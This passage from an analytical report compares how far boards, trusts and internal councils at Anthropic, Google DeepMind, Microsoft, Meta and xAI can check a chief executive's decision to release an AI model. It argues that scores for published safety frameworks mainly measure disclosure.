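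| Pay and ties | Fairly strong | The trust's share carries no financial interest | Trustees' fees and personal ties |

The trust would score 7 out of 12 by the same method that gave OpenAI's committee 6, although the trust, unlike the committee, can't stop a model's release. It would get its points for the independence of its members, who have little to do with any particular release.

A chief executive may be able to release a model over the trustees' objections simply by going ahead, whereas the founders would need a public campaign for votes to end the trust. Someone could still reasonably rank the mandate first, because such a campaign might end the trust altogether.

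Anthropic could fix much of this without changing the founders' votes. It could let the safety and risk committee delay any release for a few weeks. It could also add a third member to the committee, elected by the trust, and give the trustees the committee's papers. If the nominating committee hasn't accepted a candidate for the seventh seat within, say, 60 days, Anthropic could let the trust fill the seat alone, so that the founders would have nothing to gain from leaving it empty.

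### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The 2025 comparison of 12 safety frameworks found board-level oversight of risk at three developers, none of which is among these four companies. The companies can revise their frameworks at any time, so the details below apply to the 2025 versions.

**Google DeepMind** relies on internal councils. Under its framework of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response. The framework gave three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the first, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the second. Both work under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, so both councils receive a mark under the marking procedure.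 The Google council may be independent of Hassabis but not of Google's chief executive. The framework didn't list the councils' members or explain what happens if the councils disagree.

Under **Microsoft's** February 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance received the test results and a recommendation, then made the final decision or delegated it. The framework didn't name these officers. They answer to the chief executive, so a disputed release would stay with management unless someone took it further. The framework also mentioned internal audit and board oversight, and it let employees report concerns anonymously. Internal auditors could take a concern past the executives, but only if they report to the board and review release decisions, so an outsider should ask whether they do both.

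**Meta** makes these decisions in a similar way, but its board is weaker. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team reviewed the remaining risk and could approve the model or demand more tests and safeguards. Meta didn't say who was on the team. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and controls most of the votes, so he can replace the directors. The board is therefore marked even when it is unanimous. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at annual meetings but couldn't outvote Zuckerberg.

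**xAI** discloses the least about who could overrule its chief executive, Elon Musk. Its August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, but described no committee with the power to stop a release. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, where Musk is also chief executive, and The Straits Times writes that SpaceX's share offering in June 2026 concentrated power with him. If Musk rejected a concern at xAI, an appeal to SpaceX's chief executive would therefore go back to him. The risk owners can still catch mistakes that he would want to correct.

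### Why scores for published frameworks measure disclosure

The 2025 comparison scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The governance criteria included whether the company named people responsible for each risk, had a risk committee of managers, used internal audit and gave the board a role. These criteria are sensible, and low scores show that the companies had published little.

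But an outsider can't judge how independent a body is from such a score. Suppose one company publishes a detailed policy with a risk committee, an audit team and a promise to protect staff who speak up, but its chief executive can dismiss everyone involved. Another keeps its rules private but has a committee whose members the chief executive can't remove. The first company will score higher, although only the second has a real check on its chief executive.

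Scores also go out of date even when the policy's text doesn't change. Anthropic's 2025 policy would earn the same credit for informing the board on 21 May 2026 as on 23 May, but the trust lost its majority of sitting directors between those dates, when Kreps left. OpenAI's outdated framework has the opposite problem because it understates its committee's power.

Published scores are most useful for finding gaps. A low governance score shows which documents to ask for, and a company's refusal to provide them is also informative. An outsider still needs to check the charter, the share classes and which seats are filled, even if the score is high.
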